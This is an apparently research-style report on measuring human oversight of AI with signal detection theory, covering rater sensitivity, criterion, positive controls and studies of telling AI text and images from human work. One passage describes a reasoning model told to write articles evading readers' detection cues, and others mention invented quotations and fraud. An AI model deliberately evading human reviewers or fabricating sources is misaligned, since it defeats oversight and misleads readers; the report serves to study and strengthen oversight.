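# When Human Raters Find No Flaw: Evidence of Quality or of Rater Limits in AI Oversight

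## How to measure whether raters can see a flaw

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what AI systems produce and step in when something is wrong. They may be called evaluators, reviewers, annotators or overseers, and the outputs they check include chatbot answers, program code, images and the commands an AI agent proposes to run on a computer. In this report, a rater is anyone who judges an output and either flags a flaw in it or passes it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe such oversight as perhaps the final safeguard in many fields, and as one that fails easily.

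If raters cannot tell an AI system's flawed outputs from its sound ones and pass nearly everything in a batch, we can conclude very little about the outputs from that result alone, because at least five explanations fit it.

- The batch contains few flaws, and the raters passed it because it was good.
- A flaw exists, but the output holds no visible cue to it. An invented measurement in a neat table looks like a real one.
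- The cue is there, but the rater cannot use it, for want of knowledge, time or attention.
- The rater notices something and does not flag it, because the doubt seems too slight or because flagging costs time and goodwill.
- The rater was answering a different question. Someone judging whether an answer is polite may never check its arithmetic.

Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring similarly. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Acting on it is a separate step that requires authority, skill and willingness.

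*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily these explanations mix. In its experiment, 36 people wrote small Python functions with the help of a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks supplied with the task but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. Anyone who ran only the supplied checks saw the same result that correct code would have produced, so whether a cue existed depended partly on what the participant chose to try. Some participants ran generic checks, some never produced the input that would have exposed the fault, and some had the evidence on screen and misread it. Because the count covers only repairs, a participant who suspected a problem but gave up counts as a miss.

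Asking these participants how sure they were would not have helped much, because in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A better method is to test raters on outputs whose quality someone else already knows, and to count two things.

### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

Every judgement of this kind falls into one of four cells.

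| | Rater flags | Rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| Output is flawed | Hit | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct pass |

The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the rater flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the rater flags. Each row of the table adds up to 100%, so the whole table can be reconstructed from H, F, and the numbers of flawed and sound outputs.

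Neither rate means much without the other. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) gives the example of a memory test in which a person studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw this one" every time. That is a perfect score, but someone with total amnesia who always says yes would get it too. The test can distinguish memory from a habit of saying yes only if it also includes faces the person didn't study. Wixted says that leaving these out is surprisingly common in published research. An oversight test has the same problem if it includes only flawed outputs, because a rater can get a perfect score by flagging everything.

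Signal detection theory converts the two rates into two more useful quantities. Its roots go back to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that sensations vary at random around a true value, and psychologists and statisticians gave it its modern form in the early 1950s. The classic textbook is *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) by David Green and John Swets. The theory assumes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence that it is flawed. Flawed outputs give more evidence on average, but the amount varies among both flawed and sound outputs, so the bell curves for the two groups overlap. The rater picks a cut-off and flags any output whose evidence exceeds it.

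The formulas follow in a few lines. Measure evidence in standard deviations, centre the curve for sound outputs on 0 and the curve for flawed outputs on d′, and call the cut-off k. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The false-alarm rate is the part of the sound curve above k, which gives z(F) = −k. The hit rate is the part of the flawed curve above k, which gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting removes the cut-off:

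d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is the rater's sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them, k − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A rater with a high c needs a lot of evidence before flagging and raises few flags of any kind, while a rater with a negative c flags readily. If raters flag flawed and sound outputs equally often, H equals F and d′ is zero, whatever their cut-off.

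Percent correct, the usual alternative, mixes the two quantities. Wixted compares two people on a test of 25 old and 25 new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones, for 84% correct overall. The other recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 50% of the new ones, for 74% correct. Percent correct makes the second person's memory look worse, even though both people have a d′ of 2.0 and differ only in how readily they say yes.

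Accuracy alone can also mislead people who evaluate AI judges. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, half of which contained one planted error. The models could always see the customer review that exposed the error. When the researchers attached longer accounts of the checking that had supposedly taken place, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because the models rejected more good recommendations. Their hit rate stayed at 99% or above, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, and c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, which indicates a stronger tendency to report errors. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores might wrongly conclude that the longer accounts had fooled the models into accepting flawed recommendations.

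Chen and colleagues also report that d′ held up, at 2.42 without any account and 2.68 with the most elaborate one. This result deserves some caution because z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so a perfect hit rate needs a correction before anyone can compute d′. This problem affects most small tests. A common correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses in designing tests of AI skill, adds half a case to each count. With about 285 flawed items, all caught, the correction sets H at 285.5/286, and d′ then comes out near 2.7 almost regardless of how much higher the models' true sensitivity was. The errors were too easy to show a change in sensitivity, but the rise in false alarms does not depend on the correction.

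A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F as the cut-off moves while d′ stays fixed. A rater with a d′ of 2.12 can catch 42% of flaws at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 80% at 10%, or about 95% at 30%. These are points on one curve, and the choice among them depends on how harmful missed flaws are compared with false alarms. A more sensitive rater has a higher curve. The area under the curve summarises the curve in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen flawed output gives the rater stronger evidence of a flaw than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and about 0.93 for a d′ of 2.12.

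The formulas assume bell-shaped curves of equal width and a cut-off that stays constant during the test. Wixted notes that real ROC curves often depart from the equal-width assumption, and recommends using the area under the curve when the application matters more than the theory. Unequal widths seem especially likely for AI outputs, since a set of flawed outputs will usually mix glaring faults with subtle ones. Another option is to show raters a flawed and a sound output side by side and ask which is which. Raters then don't have to set a cut-off, so even percent correct is a fair measure. But real oversight seldom provides such pairs, and the test doesn't measure the cut-off people use at work, which is part of what one wants to know.

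These measures help distinguish the five explanations. If flaws are rare, the base rate (the share of all outputs that are flawed) is low, but it does not enter into H or F. A missing cue and an unusable cue both push d′ towards zero. Noticing a flaw without flagging it raises c. If the rater was answering a different question, H and F are calculated against the wrong reference answer (the independently obtained verdict treated as true).

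Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether a cue was missing or the rater couldn't use it. To find out, researchers have to change the rater or the working conditions and check whether the flaws are then found. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of silent defects, while self-described advanced users resolved 57.1%. The groups had only six and seven people, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that part of the evidence was available to people who knew where to look.

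### What a pass is worth

Someone who relies on a rater mostly wants to know one thing: how likely is an output to be flawed, given that the rater passed it? Call the base rate p. Flawed outputs that slip through make up a share p(1 − H) of the total. Sound outputs that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − F). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, amounts here to dividing the bad passes by all passes:

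P(flawed | pass) = p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

The same relation is easier to read in odds. Before the check, the odds that an output is flawed are p/(1 − p). A pass multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, (1 − H)/(1 − F). A ratio of 0.1 would cut the odds to a tenth. A ratio near 1 barely changes them, so the pass provides almost no evidence about whether the output is flawed.

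Three imaginary raters review 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are flawed. Anna catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound outputs. Ben catches 15% and wrongly flags 5%. Carla has the same sensitivity as Anna (d′ = 2.12), but she hates raising false alarms and flags only one sound output in a thousand. Her hit rate H is therefore about 17%, since z(H) = 2.12 + z(0.001) = 2.12 − 3.09 = −0.97.

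| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 80% | 15% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate F | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 0.61 | 2.12 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | 1.34 | 2.03 |
| Flawed outputs passed | 20 | 85 | 83 |
| Sound outputs passed | 810 | 855 | 899 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Share of passed outputs that are flawed | 2.4% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| Percent correct | 89% | 87% | 92% |

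With no check, 10% of the outputs would be flawed. Among the outputs Anna passes, 2.4% are flawed. The figure is 9.0% for Ben, whose check adds little, and 8.5% for Carla, although she sees flaws as well as Anna does. Yet Carla has the highest percent correct, and Anna scores below the 90% that someone would get by passing all 1,000 outputs unread.

A low base rate of flaws can also hide a poor rater. If Ben rates a better AI system, with flaws in only 1% of its outputs, just 0.9% of the outputs he passes will be flawed. That is lower than Anna's earlier rate, but only because the system is better. A low rate of problems after approval is therefore weak evidence that the rater's review helped.

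The number of flags alone is also not enough to work out H, F and the base rate, because one observed number can't determine three unknowns. Ben flags 60 of 1,000 outputs. He could have caught 60 of 100 flaws with no false alarms, or caught eight of only ten flaws and wrongly flagged 52 sound outputs.

Checking the flags helps distinguish Ben from Carla. Three quarters of his 60 flags are wrong, while she raises about 18 and 95% of them are right. But a manager who audits only the flags, which is easier than checking every output, will have no reason to suspect that Carla missed 83 flawed outputs.

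The exact figure for Carla depends heavily on the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide, because it comes from the far tail of one of them. If evidence from flawed outputs were one and a half times as spread out as evidence from sound ones, a rater with Anna's two rates who became as reluctant as Carla would catch about 36% of flaws, and 6.7% of the passed outputs would be flawed. This result is still much closer to Ben's than to Anna's.

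### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Carla needs a reason to flag more outputs, such as different instructions, an easier way to raise doubts, or a supervisor who does not punish false alarms. Any of these could quickly make her perform as well as Anna. They could not do the same for Ben, because to catch 80% of flaws at his current sensitivity, he would also have to flag 59% of the sound outputs, or 533 of the 900. He needs training, better tools, more time or more evidence to look at. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI judges, where low sensitivity requires a more capable model and a badly placed criterion requires recalibration.

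A high criterion can be the right choice. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best cut-off. A rater should flag an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where β is the ratio of sound to flawed outputs multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in judging a sound output to the stakes in judging a flawed one. With 900 sound outputs, 100 flawed ones and equal stakes, β is 9. At that cut-off, a rater with Anna's sensitivity would catch only 51% of the flaws, with a false-alarm rate just under 2%, but would make fewer mistakes in total than any rater with the same sensitivity and a different cut-off. If a miss does nine times the harm of a false alarm, β drops to 1 and the hit rate at the best cut-off rises to 86%. Carla's behaviour would be right for someone to whom a false alarm does about eight times as much harm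 as a miss. That may well be true of her if her employer counts complaints about held-up work and nobody counts missed flaws.

People seem to move their criterion in this way when flaws become rare. The best evidence comes from visual search, where observers look for a weapon in an X-rayed bag or a tumour in a scan. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets were rare (mostly 2% to 5% of trials) with one in which about half the trials had a target. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, but sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Small studies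 reported bigger shifts than large ones, a common sign of selective publication, so the true effect may be smaller than 1.80. These studies also involved searching images, so we can't assume the effect is the same size for people reading code or prose.

A test in which half the outputs are flawed yields plenty of data on both flawed and unflawed outputs, but it probably overstates the hit rate the same raters will reach at work, where one output in a hundred may be flawed. In the artificial baggage task cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

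When targets are rare, searchers also fixate on fewer objects per trial, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Caruso and colleagues mention a leading account with two thresholds, one for how much evidence makes something a target and one for how long to search before giving up. A criterion estimated from H and F may therefore fail to distinguish a rater who saw the flaw but dismissed it from one who stopped reading before reaching it. These raters need different help, and only a record of what each one looked at can tell them apart.

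*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missed rare targets that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested, including pairing searchers and forcing people to slow down. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised detection of rare targets. It also raised false alarms, as expected if the bursts shifted the criterion and left sensitivity unchanged.

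### Positive controls

Researchers can check whether raters see a kind of flaw by adding outputs known to contain it to the batch. Chemists do the same with a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance they are testing for. If the test comes back negative on that sample, its other negative results mean nothing. Likewise, if raters miss the known flaws, their finding nothing in the other outputs is not evidence of quality. If they catch the known flaws, finding nothing elsewhere begins to be evidence that the other outputs contain few flaws of that kind.

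A control shows only that raters can find flaws like the one planted. Raters who catch misspelled names might still miss a subtle error in a proof. The restaurant study planted only errors that a visible review contradicted, and it states that its results do not extend to concealed errors. It also checked whether the model rejected bad recommendations for the right reason, and in 98% of cases the model named the requirement that was actually violated. Without that check, a rater who complains about the wrong thing in a flawed output gets credit for finding the flaw.

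The batch also needs enough planted errors. A rater who catches five out of five might still have a true hit rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Catching thirty out of thirty would raise that lower limit to about 90%. The batch needs outputs known to be sound as well, just as the memory test needs new faces, because a rater who flags everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only hits. Peh and colleagues therefore place true but surprising statements next to the errors in their checking tasks.

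Good controls take care to make. When Peh and colleagues instructed a language model to state a falsehood about the test material, it refused, and sometimes its explanation revealed the instruction. They now let the model write its draft, then use a separate program to insert errors of the types that published research finds common in machine-written summaries.

Planted errors measure how well raters find flaws, but they don't necessarily make raters better at finding them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials (images with a known target) to breast screening did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Planted errors can also help estimate how many real flaws nobody found. A claim that a new way of checking is no worse than an old one needs a margin of acceptable loss fixed in advance, as in a non-inferiority trial.

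### Oversight as a detection task

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to the human oversight that laws and ethical guidelines now require. In their view, oversight works only if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system, and it can't do that unless the people in charge reliably detect errors, which include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They separate sensitivity (how well people can detect errors) from response bias (the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one), and ask which features of the task, the system and the person affect each. Gaube and colleagues, including Langer and Baum, later included the idea in a wider framework that treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

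The proposal's main practical merit is that a regulator could use it to measure "effective oversight". The obvious alternative is a checklist with items such as a named overseer, a training certificate and a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. Ben and Carla would both satisfy the checklist, but a test containing flaws that somebody has already identified would show in an afternoon that their oversight is ineffective.

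It is usually possible to establish whether an AI output is inaccurate. Later tests can settle whether a scan shows a haemorrhage, for example. With unfairness, as Langer and colleagues stress, somebody first has to choose a standard, and the choice can change every number in the analysis. Imagine 100 shortlists of job applicants drawn up by an AI system. One standard of fairness requires that men and women reach the shortlist at equal rates, and 20 of the lists violate it. Another requires that qualified men and qualified women have equal chances, and 20 lists violate that, ten of which also violate the first. A rater who applies the equal-rates standard perfectly has an H of 100% and an F of 0%. Measured against the equal-chances standard, the same flags yield an H of 50%, an F of 12.5% and a d′ of only 1.15. This apparent low sensitivity is a disagreement about what counts as a flaw, and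 training raters to spot unfairness will not remove it until the parties agree on a definition.

Differences in severity cause a subtler version of the problem. The theory allows the rater's evidence to come in any strength but sorts outputs into just two kinds, while real flaws range from a clumsy phrase to a fatal dose. Ben's 15% hit rate would look quite different if ten of the 100 flaws were dangerous and he had caught all ten, plus five of the trivial ones. Reporting H separately for each level of severity solves this, as long as people agree on the levels. Peh and colleagues list serious failures apart from ordinary ones, so that good work elsewhere cannot offset them in an average. One of their conditions for a serious failure is that a competent person working without AI would practically never make it. That seems a sensible rule for office work, but it gives less guidance where AI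 systems do things that no competent person does unaided, because those tasks have no ordinary professional standard.

These disputes do not arise when the reference answer is on record. For example, when raters judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text, whoever assembled the test set knows the correct answer for every item.

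## Readers telling AI text from human writing

Early research suggested that people can't recognise AI writing. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read short self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host pages. Users of real online platforms wrote some of them, and language models generated the rest. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers made no real difference, and neither did telling them after each judgement whether they had been right.

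Here the signal is AI origin, so H is the share of AI texts that readers call AI, and F is the share of human texts they call AI. In the three follow-up experiments, H was 48.4% for ordinary AI profiles and F was 48.3%, so d′ was almost zero.

Readers still agreed with one another slightly more often than they would by chance, which suggests that they shared some mistaken ideas about AI writing. To find these ideas, the researchers compared each text's features with the readers' verdicts and with the text's true source.

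| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It was really a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | A human author |
| Long words, rare word pairs | AI | A human author |
| First-person speech, family topics | A human author | Neither |

Jakesch and colleagues tested how well the two valid cues could identify AI text. They had 1,300 other people mark texts as nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them, and then classified a text as AI if at least a third of the people who read it had marked either fault. This method was right 58.8% of the time, so the texts held some evidence that the participants had failed to use. The evidence was weak, though, and the method pooled the opinions of two or three people, whereas each participant had judged alone. A better reader might have beaten 58.8% easily,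 or the texts might have held few other clues that anyone could notice. The experiments could not settle this because they found no group of readers who were good at the task.

Anyone who knows readers' mistaken beliefs about AI text can exploit them. When the researchers selected AI profiles with features that readers associate with people, participants called 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. With H at 34.3% and F at 48.3%, d′ is −0.36. A general reluctance to say "AI" can't explain a negative d′, because it would lower both H and F. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that sensitivity below zero means the judge's evidence ranks the texts in the wrong order.

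### The same articles, different readers

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelance annotators to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Each of the five batches had 30 articles from American publications such as *Scientific American* and the *New York Times*, and 30 that a language model had written to match the titles and subtitles of those articles.

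Four of the first five annotators did little better than chance at telling AI text from human writing. These four either didn't use language models at all or didn't use them for writing. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth annotator's, and all four did well on the same 60 articles.

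| First batch of 60 articles | Four annotators who don't write with AI | Five annotators who often do |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 57% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate F | 52% | 3% |
| d′, from these averages | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "human" verdict | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

When one of the four raters who were not frequent users called an article human, the odds that an AI had written it fell by only 10%. The same verdict from a frequent user cut those odds by more than 90%. The two groups' confidence ratings barely differed. The frequent users also judged the other four batches, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

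The frequent users identified the AI articles without training or feedback, so the articles contained visible signs of their origin. The other four annotators read the same 60 articles and missed those signs. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the AI articles were indistinguishable from human writing, though that would have been a possible explanation if the frequent users had failed too.

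Luck can't explain these results. The least accurate frequent user labelled 54 of the 60 articles correctly, and someone tossing a coin would do that well about once in 20 billion attempts. The researchers noticed the first of the five because of a high score on these same articles, but the five then had an average hit rate of 94% on a second batch of new articles, where lucky guessers would have scored no better than chance.

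One skilled reader is enough to prove that a cue exists, but readers who fail to find one, however many there are, may simply lack that skill. If Russell and colleagues had stopped after hiring the four annotators who don't write with AI, their result would have been much like the one from 2022. This doesn't show that frequent users would have recognised the earlier dating profiles, which were a different kind of text from different models. Showing that would require both groups to judge the same items, and even in this experiment they had only the first 60 articles in common.

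The frequent users explained each verdict in a paragraph. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of these explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They knew particular words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and some noticed that models tend to list examples in threes. The less successful annotators also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true. Participants in the 2022 experiments made much the same two mistakes.

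Russell and colleagues tried to remove the cues in two ways. In the third batch, they put the AI articles through an extra round of paraphrasing. For the fifth batch, they compiled the annotators' own lists of clues into a guidebook and told o1-Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write articles that would fool a reader using the guidebook.

| Source of the AI articles | Average H of the five | Average F of the five | H of the majority |
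|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| o1-Pro | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-Pro, told to avoid the clues | 74% | 7% | 100% |

Paraphrasing did not weaken detection. It may have made typical AI vocabulary a stronger cue, since annotators mentioned it in 88% of their correct explanations for paraphrased articles and in about 70% for the originals. The guidebook had more effect. It reduced mentions of vocabulary from 57% to 42% of correct explanations and made annotators less confident, but they still found other clues, such as a habit of giving everyone a title like "Dr." or "Prof."

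Annotator 3 accounts for almost all of the fall in the average hit rate. This annotator had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and identified 93% of the paraphrased articles, 17% of the plain o1-Pro articles and none of the o1-Pro articles written to avoid the clues. The other four annotators each identified between 87% and 100% of the articles written to avoid the clues. If Annotator 3 had been the only rater, the researchers would have concluded that o1-Pro writes just like a person.

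Five people are enough to show that the cues existed, but too few to estimate how many frequent users have this skill. The three models also date from 2024, and text from newer models may have fewer cues, or different ones that readers haven't learned yet.

### Evidence that readers miss

In the test Alan Turing proposed, a judge tries to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. A judge can fail because the answers don't differ in any usable way or because the judge misses the difference, and the usual form of the test can't show which. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by measuring how much the texts differed and by using both AI systems and people as judges.

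The texts were answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Each judge saw one human answer and one AI answer, and was told to find either the AI's or the human's. The 3,824 human participants made one judgement each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged the same pairs, each judging pairs that included its own answers.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Finding the AI's answer | Finding the human's answer |
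|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's answers | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4's answers | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People, GPT-5's answers | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5's answers | 2.09 | 2.01 |

These values can be compared with one another but not with the 3.3 from the first batch of articles. A judge who sees both texts has more information, which multiplies z(H) − z(F) by about 1.4 for the same underlying sensitivity. But each pair received only four judgements in each order, so the correction for perfect scores keeps d′ below about 2.6. GPT-5's scores as a judge are therefore close to the maximum the method allows.

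People found GPT-5's answers harder to pick out than GPT-4's, partly because GPT-5's were more like human answers. A statistical model using 12 features of the writing, such as length and punctuation, could separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. Many detectable differences therefore remained, and GPT-5 detected much of what was there when it acted as a judge. Many people, however, still treated length as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5. GPT-5's answers differed from human ones mainly in their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Frequent chatbot users gave more weight to these cues and were better at finding GPT-5's answer. This fits Russell and colleagues' findings, although frequent users had no such advantage with GPT-4's answers or when asked to find the human's.

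In this design, the judge must choose one of two answers, so the criterion, c, measures a preference for the first or second position, not reluctance to say "AI". People judging GPT-4's answers showed no consistent preference. GPT-4 favoured the first answer, with a c of −0.72 when asked to find the AI's answer and −0.37 when asked to find the human's. GPT-5 had a c of 0.02 when asked to find the AI's answer. Position bias doesn't explain GPT-4's d′ of −1.11, however. In that task, GPT-4 treated longer answers as human, although it had correctly treated them as AI in the other task.

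Zhao and colleagues also compared the reasons judges gave with the features that predicted their choices. GPT-5 often named the right features but got their direction wrong. For instance, it described greater detail as a sign of AI, although it was more likely to attribute detailed text to a human. People trying to identify GPT-5's answer did no better than chance at naming the features that predicted their choices. Lists of cues based on raters' own explanations, including the one from the 300 articles, therefore deserve some caution.

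GPT-5's success at judging AI text also doesn't extend to all language models. Laubrock tested four commercial models on German chat messages written by students and by two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Those two labeled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked the messages fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. Its low hit rate came mainly from a high criterion for calling a message AI, like that of the imaginary rater Carla. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.20 to 0.34, which is worse than guessing, and changing its criterion would not fix that. In a separate experiment, people scored 0.82 on the same messages.

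Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, studied conversation instead of finished text. They had 786 people work in teams of three over text chat on creative, ethical or analytical tasks. The researchers did not disclose that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate as AI, human or "not sure".

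| Teammate | Called AI | Called human | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

Yan and colleagues report an H of 31.7%, an F of 27.6% and a d′ of 0.117. The totals include "not sure" answers, so each of these counts as a failure to say "AI". Other ways of handling these answers affect the two measures differently.

| Treatment of "not sure" | d′ | c |
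|---|---|---|
| Counts as a pass | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Left out | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Counts as a flag | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The main finding holds whether doubt counts as a pass or a flag, because sensitivity is close to zero in every row. The choice greatly affects the criterion, though. Readers look reluctant to suspect AI if doubt counts as a pass, and almost neutral if it counts as a flag. Anyone who designs an oversight system faces the same choice, because a doubtful output must either be released or held for another check.

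The result is also precise enough to be evidence that participants discriminated poorly. The 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from −0.01 to 0.26, and even at the upper end, someone who mistook AIs for humans as often as humans for AIs would be right only about 55% of the time. The chat logs contained enough information to tell them apart, since classification software could identify the AI agents with high accuracy. Participants relied on impressions, such as how quickly a teammate replied or whether the messages sounded scripted, that had little to do with who was an AI.

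The evidence is weaker for Yan and colleagues' conclusion that nearly everyone was poor at telling AI teammates from human ones. Each participant judged only two teammates, which is far too few to identify a skilled minority. Participants also had no reason to look for an AI while they were working, and some might have done better with a warning. The annotators of the 300 articles, by contrast, knew their task from the start.

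### Who wrote it, and how good it is

None of these results shows whether the AI's writing was good. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested quality separately from readers' ability to identify AI writing in *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In the preprint's first study, 1,498 adults each read one story by a person or an AI. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers rated the AI story as better and more absorbing. They also gave a story higher ratings if they believed a person had written it.

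In two further studies, 905 adults read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at guessing the source of each. So readers can prefer one story to another without being able to tell who wrote which, and the preference must come from something in the stories themselves. The label also affected preference, but in the opposite direction. People who reported more expertise with AI guessed more accurately, while those who reported more expertise with fiction did not, so recognising AI text seems to be a different skill from knowing literature.

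The preference is modest. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with* (2026), the 1,682 participants in the published version rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. The Beijing newspaper 新京报, in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), reports that the material was three human stories and an AI version of each. Three pairs are a small sample of fiction, however many people read them, and other stories might produce a different result.

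Studies of other kinds of text have also asked readers to judge who wrote a text separately from what they thought of it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had readers of news articles rate on separate scales whether a person or a machine had written each article and whether it was legitimate or fake. Readers could not reliably distinguish articles by any of the six language models from human-written ones. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written them, and separately indicated whether they agreed. They identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

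When readers can't tell AI text from human text, the AI text resembles human writing closely enough to fool those readers under those conditions. The same is true of AI images that viewers mistake for photographs. But the readers' failure doesn't show that the text is accurate. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "human" is evidence of accuracy only if readers give it more often to accurate texts than to inaccurate ones. Readers who judge by family topics, contractions or overused words have no reason to call accurate texts human more often, because true and false texts can share all of these features.

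Text can pass as human writing even when its content is false. In the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, an AI-generated host profile about someone's children and travels was entirely false as a self-description, because it described no real person. Participants still judged about half of the ordinary AI profiles to be human-written, and about two thirds of the optimised ones.

News articles raise the same problem. A language model that writes an article from a title and subtitle has interviewed no one, so any quotation in the article is probably invented. When o1-Pro followed the guidebook, it often named real people relevant to the story. This made its articles more like human journalism, but it could also make an invented quotation more harmful. Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy, so their readers' near-perfect majority verdict does not measure it.

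Readers' ability to identify AI text doesn't show that the text is inaccurate either. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers correctly identified 112 of 160 chatbot answers and 154 of 160 human ones, a d′ of 2.3. A patient who knew the source of each answer would still have to check which advice was right.

AI origin can even be a sign that an answer is correct. The GPT-4 answers in the Turing test experiment came from a larger set in which 119 of 120 GPT-4 answers were correct, compared with 295 of 400 human answers. Zhao and colleagues used only correct answers so that judges couldn't identify the source by spotting mistakes. Suppose instead that a reader correctly identified the source of every answer in the full set, and an employer treated each "AI" verdict as a report of an error. The reader would have flagged one of the 106 wrong answers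 and 119 of the 414 correct ones, for an H of 1% and an F of 29%. A pass from this reader would multiply the odds that an answer is wrong by about 1.4.

A text's safety depends on what happens when someone acts on it, and a human style can make the outcome worse. A fraudulent message, for example, is more dangerous when it is harder to tell from a real colleague's. Jakesch and colleagues mention fraud and identity theft among the risks of text that seems more human than human writing. To find out whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice, a company therefore has to ask raters to check the advice itself and include positive controls among the answers.

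## Viewers telling AI images from photographs

People seem to have become much worse at recognising AI images as image generators have improved. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports the research group Epoch AI's results for US adults, who recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, which Das describes as close to chance.

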